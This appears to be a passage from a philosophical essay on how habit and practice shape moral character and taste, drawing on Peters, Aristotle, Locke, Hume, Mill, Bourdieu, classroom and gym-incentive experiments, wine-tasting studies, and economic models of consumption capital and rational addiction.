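The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters raised a different worry in *Reason and Habit* (1974). *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection* (Harðarson, 2021) quotes him asking how children can "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Moral education is supposed to produce adults who think for themselves and could reject what their parents taught them. But small children can't yet weigh reasons, so adults have to train them by habit, and habits work without the child's judgement and are hard to break later. The training therefore seems likely to damage the independence it aims at. Harðarson treats this as a puzzle about how training by habit could lead to independent thinking, not as a logical contradiction.

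Aristotle's work suggests the reply that reasoning has to start somewhere. He says that students need a good upbringing before they can benefit from lectures on ethics, because it gives them their starting points. He also lists habituation, with perception and induction, as a way of grasping first principles. This is plausible, since someone who has never minded unfairness won't be moved by the argument that pushing into a queue is unfair.

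Habits also affect what people notice. Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, compares virtue with expertise in sport. Expert cricket batters watch the bowler's stride and hand and have a good idea where the ball will bounce before the bowler releases it. Novices have the same view but don't know where to look. Similarly, a considerate host might notice that a guest is uncomfortable when others at the table don't.

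The reply shows that people can't reason about ethics without some habits, but not that every set of habits leaves them free to think. Elsa's cult gives its members starting points too, and a member who reasons carefully from them will probably conclude that the leader is right. Defenders of habituation therefore need to say which habits help people to question what they have learnt.

Harðarson finds a candidate in the work of the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. Locke held that people act on whatever "uneasiness" presses on them most, and he counted desire as a kind of uneasiness. His example is a drunkard who sees that drink is ruining his health and estate, but whose habitual thirst drives him to the tavern at the usual time. People in his position need to be able to put off acting on a desire while they examine it, since thinking can produce a new and stronger desire.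 Locke believed this ability comes only with practice, so he wanted children to get used to following the reason of adults until they could follow their own.

A habit of stopping to think is a much better answer to Peters than habits in general, because people can use it to examine any of their desires, including the ones their parents gave them. But they may never examine some of those. Locke also wanted parents to instil a love of praise "by all Arts imaginable", and a child who longs for her parents' praise may question all her other desires but not that one. Some commentators have called his programme authoritarian.

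Vigani tests the paradox on the habit of saying "please" and "thank you". Parents first say the words themselves and then correct the child who forgets them. Later they only ask "What do you say?", and eventually they just raise an eyebrow or wait. These prompts leave the child to work out what is missing, and over time she begins to say the words unprompted and to take pride in it. This is more than mindless drill. Vigani concedes, however, that parents could produce the same behaviour by coercion or conditioning. The reflection involved is also limited, because the child wonders what she has forgotten rather than whether she ought to say it. To consider whether she ought to, she needs the discussions of respect and gratitude that Vigani expects to accompany the habit as she grows up. How much adults may shape a child before she can take part in such discussions is a further moral question.

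### Trials in classrooms and with mentors

Economists have used random assignment to test whether training can change children's preferences. Alan and Ertac (2018), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, evaluated a course in which teachers in Turkey encouraged their own pupils to imagine their future selves and plan ahead. According to J-PAL's *Teaching Patience in Classrooms for Improved Student Decision-Making and Behavior in Turkey*, the sample covered third and fourth graders in 73 classes at 37 Istanbul schools. Pupils who took the course made more patient choices between sooner and later rewards that they would actually receive. The difference was still present almost three years later and appeared again in a second sample.

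*Fostering patience in the classroom* reports that these pupils were also less likely to get a low grade for behaviour. That result is less convincing than the pupils' choices, because Turkish teachers award the grades themselves, and a teacher who has spent months teaching patience may look for signs that it worked.

Alan, Boneva and Ertac (2019), in *Ever Failed, Try Again, Succeed Better*, ran a similar trial on perseverance in two samples of primary-school pupils. Teachers introduced one topic a week through discussion and activities, over a recommended minimum of ten weeks. Pupils who took the course were more likely to work at improving at a task, and so to succeed at it. Two and a half years later, they scored about 0.2 of a standard deviation higher on a standardised maths test, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

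In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) randomly gave some German primary-school children a mentor for a year, usually a student volunteer who spent an afternoon a week with the child. Prosociality, which covers generosity, trust and helpfulness, rose in the mentored children compared with the others, and the increase persisted in a two-year follow-up.

Aristotle said that the habits people form in youth make "all the difference". These trials support the weaker claim that adults can change what children choose and that the change can last for years. Age may also matter. In a field experiment in Uganda, a course in patience had large effects on young people but none on adults 15 months later.

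The trials provide much less evidence on whether practice makes people virtuous. The Turkish courses relied heavily on discussion, which Aristotle thought did little good by itself. The tests of patience recorded only the pupils' choices, so a child who waited resentfully for a larger reward scored the same as one who was happy to wait, a difference that mattered to Aristotle. Patience and perseverance can also serve bad ends as well as good ones. Mentoring looks more like habituation, since the child spends a year doing things with an older companion, but Kosse and colleagues can't separate the effect of these activities from that of the mentor's example or attention.

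An experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008), which Vigani cites, bears more directly on motives. Toddlers aged 20 months had chances to help an adult who seemed to need help. When they helped, some got a small material reward, some got praise and some got nothing. After the material rewards stopped, the toddlers who had received them helped less often than the others. All the toddlers had practised helping, but practising for a reward seems to have weakened their wish to help. This fits Jimenez's view that learners need to do good acts for something like the right reason from early on, and it counts against any account of habituation in which repetition alone is enough.

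## Taste improved by practice: Hume's true judges and Mill's competent judges

After weeks of listening, Daniel couldn't tell whether he had discovered something in jazz or had just got used to it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that practice not only makes a work familiar but also teaches people to notice what is in it, and that those who notice most can settle how good it is. A century later, John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about pleasures of every kind. Both relied on people who have acquired a preference to judge whether it is an improvement.

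### Hume's true judges

Hume begins with two opinions that most people hold at once. One is that nobody's taste can be wrong, because a feeling of pleasure is not a claim about the world and so cannot be false. The other is that some tastes are absurd. Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal was like thinking a molehill as high as a mountain. People still hold both opinions. Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz, in *De gustibus est disputandum*, surveyed 241 Americans, and 93 per cent had at some time said or thought that one person had better taste than another. Yet a quarter of those people defined good taste as liking the sort of thing they themselves liked.

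Hume reconciles the two opinions as follows:

1. Some works have pleased people in very different times and places. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased Paris and London.
2. So some qualities naturally please human beings.
3. Many people miss the pleasure because something interferes with it, as a fever interferes with the palate.
4. People free from such interference feel what the work is suited to make them feel, so their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

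Hume says that true judges of art have five characteristics. They have delicacy, the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture. They have practised with the art in question and compared many examples of it. They can put aside prejudice and adopt the point of view of the audience the work was made for. They also have good sense, which they need to follow how the parts of a work fit together and to judge whether it achieves its purpose.

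Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume adds that the kinsmen would have been just as right if nobody had emptied the cask, but would have found it much harder to convince anyone.

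According to Hume, a beginner can say at most that he likes a work or doesn't. With practice he learns which parts are good, in what way and how much. He may also come to like the work less, since a florid style often pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Mere exposure needn't teach anyone to notice anything, so Daniel can check whether he has learnt to hear jazz or has only grown used to it. If he has learnt to hear it, he can probably tell an inventive solo from a routine one, and he has probably gone off some of the records he enjoyed early on.

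True judges needn't all have the same favourites. Hume says that a man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that there is no point in arguing about preferences that come from age or temperament.

### The charge of circularity

Many readers have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. The philosopher Peter Kivy put the charge in three steps: good works are the ones good critics approve, good critics are the ones with the five marks, and people with the five marks are the ones who approve good works. Good sense and freedom from prejudice largely escape the charge, because people also show them outside the arts. Delicacy is harder to establish. In Hume's story, two wine tasters who detected leather and iron were proved right when the emptied barrel turned out to contain a key on a leather thong, but a painting allows no such check.

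In *Not Circular*, Windsor (2023) replies that Hume can identify good works without the judges, by seeing which ones have lasted. People can then draw general rules from those works, and the rules serve the same purpose as the key. Windsor imagines two visitors in front of Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's far hand is much too large. If the other agrees that figures in this kind of painting should have natural proportions, he has to admit he missed a flaw. The rule is only evidence, because an oversized hand may not be a flaw in a cubist picture.

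This breaks the logical circle, but critics may still influence which works last. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century to the early twentieth. Somebody has to preserve, print and teach a work before later generations can enjoy it, and Cutting's study of the Impressionists suggests that people come to prefer whatever collectors and editors show them. Hume could answer that Homer has survived under many different sets of teachers. That is a good answer for Homer, but a weak one for a painter whose reputation rests on a century of museum-going in a few countries.

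Kivy saw another difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes as a regress. Calling a critic's sense "good" is already a value judgement, so we seem to need a further standard to justify it. Hume thought that who has good sense is a question of fact, and that everyone agrees good sense is worth having. Windsor points out that some people may appreciate dance music best when drunk, so Hume's answer is easier to accept for novels than for dance music.

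### Why a contented listener should care

The American philosopher Jerrold Levinson thought circularity was the lesser problem. In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), he supposed that true judges exist and agree, and asked why anyone else should care. A woman who is happy with pop songs seems to have no reason to give them up for music that a different sort of person enjoys.

Levinson answers that lasting works have shown an unusual power to reward people, and that true judges are the people who can fully appreciate them. Their preferences are therefore a sign of where the most rewarding experiences are. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* builds on this by treating the standard as a prediction, which people want so that they can find the works that will please them most.

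The prediction is useful only to someone who could become enough like the judges. A listener with a poor ear and two free hours a week might work at string quartets for years and get less pleasure from them than from her pop songs. Levinson gives her a reason to try the quartets, which would be stronger if she had more time and a better ear, but he doesn't show that she would be mistaken to decline. A separate question is whether it can be rational to pursue a value one doesn't yet grasp.

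She may also lose something by trying. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. A critic with perfect taste offers to show him everything he is missing. Oliver is tempted, but he fears losing his particular attachment to the works he loves.

Levinson had a similar worry, that people who perfected their taste would all like the same things and lose their individuality. He replied that they would still differ in their histories, their favourites among equally good works, and their experiences of the same work. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, objects that histories and experiences are irrelevant, because Levinson had defined a person's aesthetic personality by her preferences. Riggle also doubts that sameness is what troubles Oliver, since people are usually delighted to meet someone who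 shares their taste. He thinks Oliver's fear is more like the fear of losing a friend.

Plenty of people learn to enjoy Mozart and go on loving Radiohead, so the loss isn't inevitable. But Hume gives Oliver some reason to worry when he says that "a great inferiority of beauty gives pain" to someone who knows the best work of its kind. A judge like that has gained some pleasures and lost others, and may not be the right person to say whether the exchange was worth it.

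### Mill's competent judges

Mill met this problem in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he defended the view that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. Opponents called this a doctrine fit for pigs. He replied that some pleasures are better than others, and proposed a way to find out which:

1. Pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount.
2. The people competent to compare two pleasures are those who know both and are equally able to enjoy both.
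3. Suppose almost all of these people prefer one pleasure, for reasons other than duty, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, even though it brings them more discontent. Then we are justified in thinking it higher in quality.
4. Competent judges do have this kind of preference for ways of living that use the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings. Hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in return for a full allowance of an animal's pleasures.
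5. So the pleasures of those faculties are higher.

In the third premise, the judges' preference is evidence of quality, so in principle they could be mistaken. Mill still calls their verdict final because he thinks nobody else is qualified to correct it.

The result of Mill's test depends on who counts as a competent judge. Suppose 100 people try opera. Eighty leave unmoved and never go back, and 20 persist, of whom 18 come to prefer it to musicals. If only those who persisted count, 90 per cent of the judges prefer opera, but if everyone who gave it a fair try counts, 18 per cent do. Mill needs some way, other than their dislike of opera, to tell whether the 80 failed to appreciate it or appreciated it and found it dull. A test like Hume's would help. If some of the 80 can describe what the composer was doing as well as the enthusiasts can, they should probably count as judges.

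Mill knew that many people who enjoy poetry when young give it up for idler pleasures. He explains that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", which dies if work and company don't keep it alive. On his account, these people can no longer compare the two pleasures because they have lost the ability to enjoy one of them. The same reasoning can disqualify a professor of literature if a lifetime of great novels has left her unable to enjoy a thriller. Hume's true judge is pained by inferior work, so he would often fail to meet the requirement in Mill's second premise that judges be equally able to enjoy both pleasures.

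The best judges on Mill's own terms are therefore people like the professor who still reads thrillers on trains, and these people often disagree. When they do, Mill goes with the majority. That makes sense if their verdicts are treated as evidence, but a 55 per cent majority is very weak evidence and far short of the "almost all" in his third premise. Some of the disagreement may also be the blameless kind that Hume described, which a vote cannot settle.

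Arielli (2024), in *A Taste for Habits*, quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we may prefer bridge to poetry and still think it better to prefer poetry. Mill would attribute a choice of bridge to weakness of character, and sometimes he would be right. But if he counts choices of poetry as evidence and explains away choices of bridge, his test can't fail. A tired man who plays bridge tonight also hasn't chosen to give up poetry for life, which is the kind of choice Mill's third premise concerns.

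The argument is most convincing when the alternatives are far apart, as with human and animal lives, and is much less useful for comparing opera with musicals.

### Evidence from wine

Wine is well suited to testing Hume's view that practice improves taste, because researchers can hide the label and pour the same bottle twice. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings. People without wine training liked the expensive wines slightly less than the cheap ones, while there were signs that people with training liked the expensive wines more.

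So training seems to change what people enjoy, and it brings their enjoyment closer to the market's ranking. Hume would expect this if the market tracks quality, but a course that taught students to like whatever the trade charges most for would have the same effect. Levinson's contented listener also has a counterpart among wine drinkers, the novice who takes the experts' advice and will pay more for bottles she enjoys no better, at least until she has trained.

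Robert Hodgson's *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) is more damaging. Between 2005 and 2008, panels of four expert judges received flights of 30 wines in which three samples came from the same bottle. About one judge in ten scored all three samples within a single medal group, while another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

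Hume might reply that he relied on a joint verdict, never on a single judge. Averaging does reduce independent errors. If each judge's score strays by about 4 points, the average of four judges strays by about 4/√4 = 2 points. But averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, such as a fashion for heavily oaked wines. And Hodgson found that even with four judges to a panel, only about half the panels gave awards that depended on the wine alone.

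Sancho's kinsmen detected leather and iron in the wine, and anybody could check the cask to see whether they were right. Hodgson's judges instead had to rate whole wines on a scale of merit, tasting many in a row. Someone may be very good at the first task and erratic at the second. The study is therefore a stronger reason to distrust medals than to doubt that practice teaches people to taste more of what is in a wine.

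### Taste as status

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered a different explanation of why educated people agree. In *Distinction* (1979) he observed that what passes for good taste is usually the taste of the dominant class. As Bonard and colleagues summarise him, people show their class both by what they enjoy and by how they enjoy it, ideally with detached attention to form. This makes their social position look like natural superiority, even if nobody intends it. They learn the taste at home and at school, and it comes to feel like their own.

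A clerk who takes up chamber music to impress his employer may come to hear a great deal in it, so a taste's origin in social ambition doesn't show that the music lacks merit. But Bourdieu weakens the argument from agreement. If Hume's judges went to the same few schools, their joint verdict may reflect their schooling as much as the works, and the same goes for Mill's majority. Agreement between critics with very different upbringings would be better evidence.

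Matthew Kieran argues in *The Vice of Snobbery* (2010) that the problem also affects individual judgements. A snob's opinion of a work depends on the standing it gives him, so even when he is right he isn't justified. Snobbery is also common and hard to detect in oneself, so sincere people can't easily be sure they are free of it. An experiment by Hilke Plassmann and colleagues (2008) supports him. People tasted the same wine twice, with a different stated price each time, and reported enjoying it more when they thought it cost more. They weren't necessarily lying, since activity in a part of the brain associated with pleasure rose as well.

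Kieran's remedy lies in the appreciator's character. Good appreciators care about the work and keep checking whether something else is moving them. A wine drinker can check easily by tasting blind, but a concertgoer has only rougher methods, such as noticing whether she plays the music when she is alone.

### Acting as if

Nearly everyone who deliberately acquires a taste spends some time acting like an enthusiast before becoming one. Arguments alone rarely get a person past this stage. Arielli notes that a good case for atonal music may convince someone that it is important without making her enjoy it. In an earlier paper, *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste*, Arielli (2016) lists what people do instead. They act as though they already had the taste, spend time with people who have it, copy their manners and vocabulary, and attend only to the good points of whatever they are trying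 to like.

The philosopher Kevin Melchionne distinguishes acquired tastes from tastes that people discover they have. He treats acquired tastes as a kind of adaptive preference, one that people adjust to fit their circumstances. The usual example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Someone acquiring a taste does the opposite and decides that the grapes she has are sweet. Melchionne thinks this often takes some self-deception. He still considers acquired tastes valuable, but thinks that relying on them too much can distort a person's taste as a whole.

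In *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, Melchionne argues that people often exaggerate or suppress their responses to art without knowing it. People can also misremember how much they enjoyed something, because they judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. They may remember a dull concert as a good one if it had a thrilling finale. Melchionne therefore puts more trust in what people say about their tastes when their behaviour supports it.

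Arielli goes further and calls the ability to deceive oneself a tool of autonomy, since it frees people from the tastes they happen to have. He compares it with Aristotle's advice to become just by doing just acts. But one of his examples shows the danger. A woman in Nazi Germany who loves modern art hides her love and sneers at the art in public, until the strain of pretending makes her contempt real. She uses the same method as the eager concertgoer, but her case is terrible because she is afraid to stop and because her new taste protects her only by destroying one she cherished.

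Ambition is a less objectionable motive for acquiring a taste than fear. Mimesis Journals' *Acquired Taste* (2018) reports the common criticism that tastes acquired for status are inauthentic and likely to vanish when they stop being useful, but it allows that the pleasure may be real while it lasts. An employee who learns to love tennis because his boss plays harms nobody, and he may still play after he changes jobs.

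Pretending to have a taste is harmless as long as the person knows she is pretending and her attempt to acquire the taste can fail. Going to ten concerts and clapping with everyone else is fine, because she may still go home bored and admit it. Attending only to the good points is riskier, because she has stopped looking for evidence that she should give up. She also shouldn't let others rely on a judgement she doesn't yet have. Telling a friend after the second concert that the band was superb would have been a small politeness on Daniel's part, but writing that in the review would have misled people deciding whether to go.

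## Economic models: taste as accumulated skill and beneficial habit

Some economists would say that Daniel's tastes never changed. In their view, he always wanted the enjoyment that music can give, and his weeks of listening made him better at getting it from jazz. Practice then looks like an investment, because it takes time and effort now and brings more enjoyment later, and one can work out when a taste is worth acquiring.

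### Consumption capital

The best-known statement of this view is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977). They thought there was nothing to argue about in tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, tastes will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually take the Latin proverb to mean instead that argument has to stop once a disagreement turns out to be about taste.

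Stigler and Becker distrusted explanations that appeal to taste because such explanations are too easy to give. An economist who says that people go to more concerts because they have come to like concerts has mostly restated the change. Stigler and Becker wanted economists to keep looking for changes in prices and incomes, both broadly defined. They admitted that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness.

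Music was an obvious difficulty for Stigler and Becker. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They replied that people want "music appreciation" rather than hours of music as such, and that they produce it from listening time and "consumption capital", the skill and experience built up through earlier listening.

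Suppose a woman values an hour of her time at $20. As a beginner, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening, so each unit costs her $20. A year later she gets four units from an hour, so each costs her $5. She now consumes more appreciation for the same reason she would buy more strawberries if they became cheaper, and her underlying taste for it has not changed.

One prediction is that young people have more reason to take up music than old people, because early listening is partly an investment and old people have fewer years left to enjoy the return. Another is that an experienced listener may spend less time on music than a novice and still get more out of it.

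"Appreciation" is the sort of deeper, fixed want that Ammann thought one could posit behind any change in preferences. Stigler and Becker can answer that their version makes predictions, such as the one about age. But a theory in which practice changes people's tastes could make much the same predictions, since older people would still have less time to enjoy a new taste.

### Good habits and bad habits

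Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the idea into a general model of habits. A person's utility depends on how much of something she consumes now, *c*, on the stock *S* that her past consumption has left, and on everything else she buys. The stock changes from one period to the next by a simple rule:

*S* next period = (1 − *d*) × *S* + *c*

Here *d* is the share of the stock that fades each period. If a listener has a stock of 50, loses a tenth of it each month and hears three hours of music this month, she starts the next month with 0.9 × 50 + 3 = 48.

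Becker and Murphy use "addiction" very broadly, for any case where consuming more of something now leads a person to consume more of it later. They include jogging, religion and music as well as heroin. The technical name for this pattern is adjacent complementarity. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, give the condition for it, which applies near a level of consumption that the person could keep up indefinitely:

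(*σ* + 2*d*) × *u*<sub>cS</sub> > −*u*<sub>SS</sub>

*u*<sub>cS</sub> measures how much a larger stock increases the enjoyment of consuming a little more. −*u*<sub>SS</sub> measures how quickly the stock's own benefits diminish, or its harms increase, as it grows, and *σ* is the rate at which the person discounts the future. So a habit forms more easily when past consumption adds a lot to present enjoyment, and when the person is impatient or the effects of the past fade fast.

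A habit or addiction is beneficial if a larger stock raises the person's utility, with her current consumption held fixed, and harmful if it lowers her utility.

Suppose a drinker gets 1 unit of pleasure from his first drink. Past drinking builds up a stock, and each unit of it adds 0.1 to the pleasure of a further drink but lowers his well-being by 0.5 every day, whether he drinks or not. With a stock of 10, a sober day is worth −5 and a day with a drink is worth −5 + 2 = −3. He therefore drinks, but he would be at 0 if he had never started. A music lover's past listening also makes her want more music, but it leaves her better off.

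Becker and Murphy call such behaviour rational when the person foresees these effects and plans for them. Impatient people give the later effects little weight, so they consume more harmful goods and fewer beneficial ones. Becker and Murphy therefore expect drug addicts to focus on the present and joggers on the future.

### Learning to like opera

In a hypothetical example, a listener's enjoyment of her next hour of opera is −2 + 0.1*S*, where *S* is the number of hours she has already heard, and she forgets nothing.

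| Hours already heard | Enjoyment of the next hour | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −15.5 |
| 20 | 0 | −21 |
| 30 | 1 | −16.5 |
| 41 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 8 | 295 |

The first 20 hours are unpleasant, and she loses a total of 21 units over them. The 21st hour is neutral, and every hour after that is pleasant. By the end of the 41st hour she has made up her losses, and after 100 hours she is 295 units ahead.

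A short-sighted listener, who considers only the next hour, will never start. That hour is worth −2, so she stays at home, her stock stays at zero, and she faces the same choice the following week. A listener who cares about the future but doesn't know that she will come to enjoy opera also stays at home, because she assumes every hour will be like the first and expects 100 hours to be worth −200.

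Staying away can also be sensible. A woman who will only ever have time for 30 hours would end up 16.5 units worse off if she started. Even with unlimited time, she should decline if she discounts each hour by more than about 5 per cent relative to the one before, because the pleasant hours come too late.

A teacher could tell the uninformed listener what to expect. For the short-sighted one, a course equivalent to ten hours of listening would reduce her largest cumulative loss from 21 units to 5.5, and she would break even after 21 hours instead of 41. Cheap tickets or good company could also make up the loss on each early hour. This would take just over 21 units of subsidy in total, after which she would keep listening without a subsidy.

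Because she forgets, the pace of listening matters. If she hears one hour a week and loses 5 per cent of her stock each week, the stock approaches 20 but never passes it, so opera never becomes pleasant. With two hours a week, she passes 20 after about 14 weeks and continues towards 40. Becker and Murphy's model has similar thresholds. A habit grows if the stock is above a certain level and otherwise dies out, so a temporary event can have permanent effects. Their example is a soldier who becomes addicted to heroin under the stress of war and stays addicted at home.

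The example leaves out the hardest part of the real decision, which is that a beginner doesn't know how fast her enjoyment will rise. If it rose by 0.01 an hour instead of 0.1, she would have to sit through 200 hours before opera stopped being unpleasant. Her teacher doesn't know the figure either, and may be estimating it from the pupils who stayed.

### What lasts after the payments stop

The opera example implies that a temporary payment can create a lasting habit if it continues until the activity becomes pleasant. Charness and Gneezy tested this by paying students to go to the gym. At the University of Chicago, one group of 40 students got $25 for going once. Another group of 40 got the $25 and another $100 for going eight more times in four weeks. In the seven weeks after the payments ended, the second group averaged 1.24 visits a week, up from 0.60 before the experiment. Attendance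 hardly changed among the students paid for a single visit or among 40 others who weren't paid to go.

In a second study in San Diego, everyone received $175, so extra money couldn't explain any difference between the groups. Students who had to go to the gym eight times in a month went from 0.52 visits a week to 1.46 over the following 13 weeks, while those without this requirement went from 0.81 to 1.10. In both studies, the whole effect came from people who had been going less than once a week. The regulars in San Diego went slightly less often afterwards. Payment may have weakened their own motivation to exercise, as rewards seem to have weakened the motivation of Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers to help, but the drop was too small to be sure.

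Charness and Gneezy had to stop counting gym visits at the end of the school year, and later results have been less encouraging. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, studied 1,000 employees of a large American company, some of whom could earn $10 per gym visit for four weeks. The payments doubled attendance, but only a quarter of the increase remained in the first month after the payments ended, and most of that was gone by the second. Another gym experiment, by Dan Acland and Matthew Levy, had reported a lasting habit, but *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* found errors in the published estimates, and the corrected estimates don't confirm that the habit lasted.

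Royer and colleagues got better results with a second group of employees, who could stake their own money on continuing for two more months after the payments ended. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 12 per cent accepted, yet the group as a whole kept half of its increase during that time and was still going more often a year later. The pledge may have helped because it gave people more practice, or because they still needed help with self-control after the first month. Only the first explanation fits the opera example.

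*Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017) reports the most ambitious experiment, which studied handwashing with soap in 2,943 households in rural West Bengal. There, 79 per cent of mothers volunteered that soap removes germs, but only 14 per cent said they used it before eating. When asked why they didn't wash with soap, 57 per cent of households said, unprompted, that they didn't have the habit. The researchers gave some households soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded every use. Some of these households also got feedback on their washing and, for each day they washed before dinner, a ticket they could exchange for household goods.

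According to the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), households with tickets washed their hands at dinnertime 62 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those with only a dispenser. They kept washing more than the others for several months after the tickets stopped, then fell back to the same level. But the next winter they again washed nearly twice as much as the others. This doesn't fit a model in which habit is a stock that steadily fades, because the two groups should have had much the same stock by then. Cold weather or coughing children may have revived a dormant habit, or reminded people of the tickets.

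Hussam and colleagues also tested whether people foresee their own habits. They told some households that monitoring would begin in two months, and these households washed 39 per cent more than households that weren't expecting it. A forward-looking person would do this, since practice now makes washing easier later. A sticker on the dispenser showed the date and could have worked as a reminder, but households expecting three times as many tickets had the same kind of sticker and did not wash more. The researchers explain that the extra tickets had little effect even when they came, so these households had little to prepare for.

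People seem to show less foresight about their phones. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found that temporary payments for using social media less had lasting effects, and that people gave little thought to how habits form. They estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. These payments helped people break a harmful habit, whereas those in the gym experiments helped people form a beneficial one.

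Gym records and soap sensors don't measure whether people enjoyed what they did. A student who still goes to the gym in May may have come to like it, or she may only have learned practical things, such as where the lockers are. Hussam and colleagues tried to rule out the second kind of explanation by giving every household with a dispenser time to get used to it. Even so, a mother may wash her hands more readily each evening without liking it any better.

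### If tastes do change

Other economists accept that tastes change. In Robert Pollak's models from the 1970s, what a household buys this year helps determine what it will regard as a necessity next year, though the household doesn't take this into account when it buys. If a man comes to need half as many concerts as he went to last year, he will need five after a year with ten. After a year with twenty, he will need ten, so the number that used to delight him will be only just enough. Practice makes a listener better at enjoying music in Stigler and Becker's account, but in Pollak's it can also make her harder to please, which is the problem of expensive tastes.

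Welfare economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, so changing tastes pose a problem for them. Herbert Gintis used education as his example in a 1974 article, *Welfare Criteria with Endogenous Preferences*. According to Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, he thought that changeable preferences made the fundamental theorems of welfare economics false. The first of these theorems holds that, under certain conditions, a competitive market produces an outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. One school might teach children to want only the jobs their town already offers, while another might prepare them for many different lives. Both could produce satisfied adults, so a parent can't judge which school is better by satisfaction alone.

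Albert and Hahnel think economists can correct their estimates as they already do for job training, by counting later benefits as well as immediate losses. In the opera example, the first hour is worth −2 by itself, but it adds 0.1 to the value of each later hour. For someone who will hear 99 more hours, its full value is therefore −2 + 9.9 = 7.9. This calculation assumes that her enjoyment can be measured on the same scale throughout. If her standards have changed as well as her skill, it isn't obvious whether to use her earlier scale or her later one.

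In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging an outcome by preferences that depend on it to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. The rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed, so he looks for a law governing how preferences change. He suggests that people are conservative, in that they tend to favour what they have, and once they have moved to something else, they tend to favour that. He calls such preferences "adaptive", but he doesn't mean the self-deception of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

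He wants to rule out preferences that change in a circle. A woman who listens to pop might pay £10 to switch to jazz. Once used to jazz, she would pay £10 to switch to opera, and once used to opera, £10 to go back to pop. She approves of every step but ends up where she started, £30 poorer. Albert and Hahnel quote a writer's childhood fantasy of a landscape that changes as one walks, so that one can get anywhere without going uphill. If preferences behaved like that, it would be meaningless to say that someone's life had improved.

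Von Weizsäcker proves that, under certain technical conditions, adaptive preferences rule out such circles. Conversely, he proves that if improvements never go in a circle, and what a person eventually buys on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial tastes, then her preferences are adaptive. A fixed ranking, much like a utility function, then shows which situations she can reach from which others by steps she prefers at the time. Economists can therefore speak of progress even though her tastes change.

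This improves on saying that nobody can compare the two conditions. But the second condition is demanding, since many people's adult tastes seem to depend on where they began. The conservatism also makes people's later opinions weaker evidence. Von Weizsäcker describes innovations that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of once they have them, and he counts these as improvements. But if people tend to favour whatever they have, they will often approve of bad changes too.

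*A Reformulation of Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* takes a different approach, adding to the usual measure of welfare a "moral evaluation function" that ranks outcomes by virtue alone. This is Aristotelian in spirit, but it requires somebody to decide what counts as virtue, and von Weizsäcker wanted to judge an economy without imposing anyone's values on the people in it.

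### Lessons, lies and captivity

Stigler and Becker extended their model to advertising, arguing mainly against Galbraith. They held that an advertisement gives people knowledge, "whether real or fancied", of what a product will do for them, and does not change what they want. If it persuades a woman who wants prestige that a bracelet will bring it, she will pay more for the bracelet, though her desire for prestige has not grown. In the model, a false advertisement can raise her demand in the same way as a true one.

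An article in Mises Daily, published by a free-market institute, complained that Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes in taste by definition. The complaint is more serious for ethics than for prediction. If every new taste is new skill or knowledge, then Daniel's friend and Elsa's cult did the same kind of thing, and the model alone can't explain why only the cult did wrong.

A defender could reply that the model allows some criticism. The woman with the bracelet gets less prestige than she paid for, and an economist can count that as a loss. The model also classes some addictions as harmful. But Stigler and Becker point out that "harmful" in their sense doesn't mean unwise. They hold that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone stopped him. Neither criticism applies to Elsa, who may have no false beliefs about jazz and whose new capital is of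 the beneficial kind.

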